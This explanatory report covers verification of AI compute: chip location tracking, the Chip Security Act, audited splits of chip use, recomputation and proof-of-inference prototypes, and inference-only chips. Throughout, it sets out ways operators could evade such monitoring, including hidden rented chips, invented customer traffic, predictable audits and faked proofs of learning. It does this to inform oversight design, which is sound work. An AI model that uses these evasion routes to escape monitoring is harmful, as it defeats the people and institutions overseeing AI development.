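Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. The check would fail if a smuggler took only a few of them. It wouldn't reveal the group's location, so someone could move the whole group at once undetected.

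### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can report where its chips are, and it released the software generally in May 2026. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly for managing data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings on the chips' condition and location to a service Nvidia runs. The software cannot switch chips off. Participation was voluntary when Jacobs described the product in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, so a smuggler could decline to install it.

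Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised physical checks after delivery.

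TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small start compared with the estimated 1.28 million Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2025. The company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that it has not given a timetable or explained how it will check locations during audits.

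Nvidia says the software works with Hopper chips but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. This makes it less useful for the H100s and H200s, the Hopper chips involved in many of the smuggling cases. The H100 demonstration suggests that the chip itself may not be what prevents this confirmation on Hopper.

Like an inspection, the software can show where a chip is but not who is using it remotely.

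### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill was introduced in May 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* that the vote was unanimous.

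Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the tracking requirement was likely to become law.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted. The department could choose signal checks, or regular audits or inventories at the customer's site. Chipmakers would have to report suspected diversions to the government, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

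*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The sampling calculations above assume that an owner can't predict which chips inspectors will choose, and an owner who knows the date of an audit can bring servers back for it.

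The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product make his account plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* also cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Google's parent company tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

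Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives also argue that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors. Some buyers fear that a tracking device could also disable their chips. In reply, Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. That may not reassure buyers for long, because Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

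Even if the law works well, it will cover much less than Shavit's registry would. It applies to chips exported from the United States or transferred abroad, so it doesn't cover those that stay in American data centres or those that Chinese companies make for themselves. It also deals only with where chips are, so a company could train any model on a chip that stayed at its approved address.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

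The tools for locating chips are much closer to use than those for establishing what the chips computed.

| Component | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Security features that check a chip's software | Some versions common, but not proven against governments |
| Location by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Proof of learning | Tested, and researchers found ways to fake it |
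| Recognising training from power use | Tested in simulations and on small systems |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Proposed, probably with minor changes to existing equipment |
| Snapshots of model parameters | Proposed |
| Network taps that check declared work | Proposed, with the analysis still unsolved |
| Trusted data centres for re-running work | Proposed |
| Worldwide registry starting at the factory | Proposed |

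Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they discuss need years of development, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

### Secrecy and cost

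Developers would be reluctant to give inspectors their data and parameters, which are worth stealing. Shavit therefore proposes that inspectors at first receive only hashes. The developer would later load the real files into a small data centre that both sides trusted, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. Its computers would confirm that the files matched the hashes, repeat the chosen stretches of training and report whether the developer had passed.

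This protects the files only if the data centre is secure, and Scher and Thiergart call a facility that rival governments both trust "a tall order". Cryptographic methods can prove some facts about data without revealing the data, but Shavit finds them too slow for large training runs. Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could concentrate power in whoever controls it. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

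The snapshots could cost more than the inspectors. If each chip saved one every ten days, the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would save about 1,640 a day, or one every 53 seconds. Chips in a training run work in step, so in the worst case all of them would wait while one saved its snapshot. One-second pauses would then waste about 2% of the run's time, and ten-second pauses about 19%. With 100,000 chips, one-second pauses would waste about 12%. Shavit thinks developers would accept a loss of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

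If chips saved snapshots less often, every hundred days on average, only 26% of the chips in a thirty-day run would have a snapshot of it. Inspectors would then need about 3.7 times as many samples, which would raise Shavit's figure of 232 people to about 850.

### Older chips and uncooperative governments

When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. He expects older chips to matter less as faster ones replace them, but admits that they set a minimum size for the runs his system can detect. Their share of the world's computing power will fall quickly if sales keep growing, but they can do as much training as before until they wear out, and for a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP that amount matters more than their share.

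Baker and colleagues would therefore add network taps and sensors to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners would still have to present their chips to be fitted, which smugglers would not do.

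A government has more ways to cheat than a company. It could order a chipmaker to hide a flaw that switches off the snapshots, or build a secret chip factory. Shavit proposes making the designs of the security components open, so that rivals could look for hidden flaws, and monitoring sales of chipmaking machines to find new factories. But a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection here and recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most important chips.

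A government could also divide a secret run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of around 5,000 chips large enough to contribute to one, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. They prefer tracking the chips to searching for hidden buildings, because all the chips come from a few factories. This requires the countries with those factories to take part, including China, whose chip production outsiders already struggle to estimate.

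Shavit's scheme also needs the continuing consent of the governments it monitors. He argues that they might agree in return for the same monitoring of their rivals, and that chipmakers might regain markets that export controls have closed. If a government later turned inspectors away, he would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. Inspectors would still have to find out which chips the government had used and how much training it had done on them.

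## Audited reports of how companies use their chips

Shavit's design needs chips that save snapshots and governments that admit inspectors, and neither is ready. A company willing to let auditors into its offices could account for its chips much sooner. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, for example between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

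Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants these reports as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. He considers the audit essential and publishing the results desirable but optional. He rates his confidence in the arguments as medium.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had already listed data-centre usage reports among the next steps for regulation. In Lifland's version, auditors would check the reports, whereas regulators now rely on figures that companies report themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

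### Seventy, twenty-five and five per cent

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests quotas that companies might have to report their chip use against. Under one option, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable.

OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, so it would have had to make drastic cuts. Even so, 5% of its fleet at the end of that year was about 87,000 H100-equivalents. That much hardware could perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation using 16-bit numbers, well above California's threshold.

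The categories are hard to apply because most research improves both safety and capability. The August proposal avoids this judgement by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's production code for fear of revealing it, which would make their work less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

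A company could also hide research in the customer share. An outside firm could rent the company's model, use it to write training data and send the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A percentage limit also allows more chips as a company's fleet grows. If the fleet grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, after two and a half years the 5% would be as large as the whole original fleet.

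### The split and the inventory

Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see did what the company says, and that the company has no other chips. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development needs both checks, unless it is as extreme as switching the chips off. A company could evade almost any other limit by moving the forbidden work to unmonitored chips.

This applies even to rules that never mention computing power. Another option in the August proposal would let companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to check that no internal project was running a newer model, that customers were not using one to do research for the company, and that researchers had no access to one on hidden chips.

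Safety requirements need the same checks, because a regulator must be able to restrict a company that fails to meet them. If the penalty is a halt to large training runs, someone has to confirm that the company isn't carrying one out in any of its data centres.

Lifland also wants to slow everyday research. If only large training runs stop, researchers will keep finding better methods, and the company can apply them all at once when training resumes. He calls this a "software overhang" and adds that rivals could steal the unused methods. Small experiments need few chips, so auditors would need an especially complete inventory to rule them out.

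His argument is strongest against a company determined to cheat. Such a company can hide a data centre only if its employees keep quiet about it. The AI Futures Project itself suggested in August that staff interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough to verify the split.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt that the benefits of companies slowing down clearly outweigh the drawbacks. For now, they favour preparations with fewer drawbacks, such as more openness about automated AI research and faster development of verification technology. If a slowdown became necessary, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and existing products. A government would need some record of how companies used those resources to know whether they had done this.

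### An invented ledger

Suppose a company declares a million H100-equivalents and divides them as the August proposal requires. Auditors find every share correct to within one percentage point. But the company has also rented 50,000 H100-equivalents through an affiliate, left them out of the inventory and used them all for research.

| Use | Declared | Actual | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 700,000 | 700,000 | 66.7% |
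| Published safety research | 250,000 | 250,000 | 23.8% |
| Other AI research | 50,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 100% |

The inventory omits less than 5% of the company's chips, yet the company is doing twice as much research as it declared. Error in the audited split could account for only another 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The chips missing from the inventory could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

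The auditors would need an inventory accurate to about 1% to limit hidden research to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Public estimates are much less accurate. The top of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is about twice the bottom. Auditors with access to contracts and invoices could do much better, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so they would also need records from cloud providers. A chip registry would help auditors find the chips a company owns, but not those it rents under another name. The missing chips would draw about 70 MW if they were H100s, which is enough to make a new site visible in satellite images but easy to overlook on a large provider's existing campus.

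The ledger also has to be in H100-equivalents. If the limit were 5% of chips, a company with 500,000 H100s and 200,000 B200s could reserve 35,000 B200s for research, which is nearly 9% of its computing power.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Auditors can't watch a million chips, so they would check a company's declared split of chip use by repeating a small part of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system for doing this that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. The system is meant for agreements between rival states, but company auditors could use the same steps.

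As in Shavit's scheme, the operator first gives the auditors only hashes of its records, then loads a random sample of the records into a secure computer that repeats the work. Here the computer also compares the results with the traffic that network taps recorded between the chips. It could report that a job matched without revealing what a customer had asked.

If an operator trained a model and later invented customer conversations to account for the time, no traffic would match those conversations. But auditors can't tell from genuine conversations how many chips produced them, so they also have to reconcile the totals.

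Suppose the company in the ledger says that its 700,000 customer-serving H100s ran a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so at 10% utilisation the chips could process 30 trillion tokens a day. If customer traffic accounts for only 24 trillion, 140,000 of the chips, nearly three times the number declared for research, may have been doing something else. Or all the chips may have been serving customers at 8% utilisation. Checking a sample of replies would not settle which, because every reply in it could be genuine in both cases.

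### What the prototypes have shown

The engineering company Amodo Design has developed a recomputation method. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), it repeats portions of a workload and compares the outputs, so auditors can confirm that a data centre is running an approved model instead of training a new one. The article doesn't give error rates or the number of chips the company tested.

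Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs its software in a protected part of the chip and reports only whether the chip is running a given model or training. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a demonstrator with 16 H100s, which the project apparently plans to build. The company says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Free Times points out that both companies' methods depend on the inspected party's cooperation and would miss training in a hidden data centre, so they can help check the split but not the inventory.

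Anthropic has released more detailed measurements for FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. The provider publishes a short mathematical commitment to the model's parameters. It can then produce a proof for any reply, and others can check that proof without seeing the parameters.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

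Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as normal processing, which makes proving every reply impractical. At that rate, proving one reply in a thousand would add 7 to 9% to the total chip time, and proving one in ten thousand would add less than 1%. Auditors could therefore use such proofs for random checks, provided the company couldn't predict which replies they would choose.

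FlashProve also requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers checked 192 replies from conventional floating-point software against this version, and none matched its top choice at every token. A provider would have to change how it serves its models, or auditors would have to accept a looser match that gives weaker assurance. The code is an unmaintained research project, and Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services.

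### Approved models only, or training as well

Researchers disagree about how much of this auditors should attempt. Inference is simpler to check than training, because an auditor can repeat one reply from a known model, whereas each step of a training run depends on all the steps before it. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. If every chip in a data centre is running only approved models, auditors don't need to measure any training.

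That works best for a complete pause. A company with a research allowance will train something, so auditors also have to limit how much. One way is to keep the research chips separate. In the invented ledger, auditors could verify inference on 700,000 H100-equivalents, check the published safety work on 250,000 and leave the remaining 50,000 unchecked for research. Even at 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, those 50,000 could perform no more than 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. The auditors would still have to check that nobody had secretly connected them to the other chips.

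A more serious problem is that an approved model can do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules against such work and suggests running classifiers over users' prompts, the model's use of software tools and its outputs. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the classifiers would give high confidence in compliance only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results to train a model on its large, monitored one. During a pause, it could also use approved models to write training data for later. Audits of finished models might catch some of this, but only after the new model existed.

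Reading prompts also makes inspections more intrusive. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and argues that each increase in assurance may expose valuable secrets. The article compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections could have been used as cover for spying, and the final treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Governments might similarly accept a check that only confirms chips run approved models, but refuse one that examines their research.

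### Chips that cannot train

Auditors would have less to check if most chips were incapable of training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a ten-year pause that relies on such chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. The design of these chips would restrict the operations needed for training, and manufacturers could also make them reject unapproved models. A chip's type would then indicate what it could have computed.

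AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an extreme example, the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas with the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into its silicon. Taalas claims it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, though nobody had published independent tests. The chip can still load small sets of extra parameters, which allow some changes to the model after manufacture.

Chips designed for inference may still be able to train models. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia is already producing the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips for generating text. The rack has very little memory for its speed, which would make it awkward for training a large model. But its 315 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second would count as about 160 H100-equivalents if that is the dense rate. As such racks spread, totals in H100-equivalents will become a less accurate measure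 of how much training the world's chips could do. A treaty would also need a precise test for "inference-only", since a manufacturer's label would not be enough.

Fithian and Holliday argue that governments could enforce the change because so few companies make the necessary equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a halt in production is feasible. They note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and that secret factories can't currently make frontier AI chips.

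Existing chips are a harder problem. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s, less than 1% of the 31 million H100-equivalents estimated for mid-2026. A census that missed 1% of the world's computing power could therefore miss enough chips to train another Astra, if somebody gathered them in one place.

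Fithian expects good records because businesses report expensive computers to reduce their taxes. Buyers of smuggled chips have less reason to report them. Even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, 300,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold.

In Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen acknowledge that countries might not sustain the pause without a complete enough census. But they argue that a model well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that its developer would have to pretend throughout that the chips were serving customers.

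Fithian also says that China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 clearly support this only if smuggled chips are left out. If they are included, China's total could be from 1.3 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million.

More efficient training would gradually weaken the pause. Training on 100,000 Blackwells for five months uses about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. If the compute needed for the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years about 1,700 H100s could reach that capability in ninety days, and after ten years seven H100s could. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The three authors accept that how long the pause could last depends partly on these gains.

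Inference-only chips would also not stop people from getting better answers by using more computation for each one. *The Closing Window* lists this "inference scaling" among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates it almost impossible to reverse.

Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen warn that, without regulation, the pause could also entrench the companies whose models had approval as privileged monopolists. They would allow internationally governed sites where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared research. Inspectors at those sites would again have to check what the chips were computing.

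### What companies have promised and published

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, this access would include internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could also audit how a company divides its chips, but Holland & Knight's description of the proposal doesn't mention a complete chip inventory.

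In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal figures for a different measure, perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. He proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the disclosure but notes that it covers only pre-training and that scores depend on how each developer splits text into tokens. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although training after pre-training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable.

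Perplexity has one advantage over a count of chips, because it also reflects improvements in efficiency. But it measures the model a training run produces, so it can't show how much of a company's computing power went to research, safety or customers.

Anthropic says that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with pacing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). Those proofs cover individual replies, so a company could prove every reply without disclosing how it uses its other chips.

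The law firm Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction on output or innovation. A company could publish its own audited split of chip use without such an agreement, but a shared 5% cap on research would be much riskier unless the government required it or Congress created an exemption.
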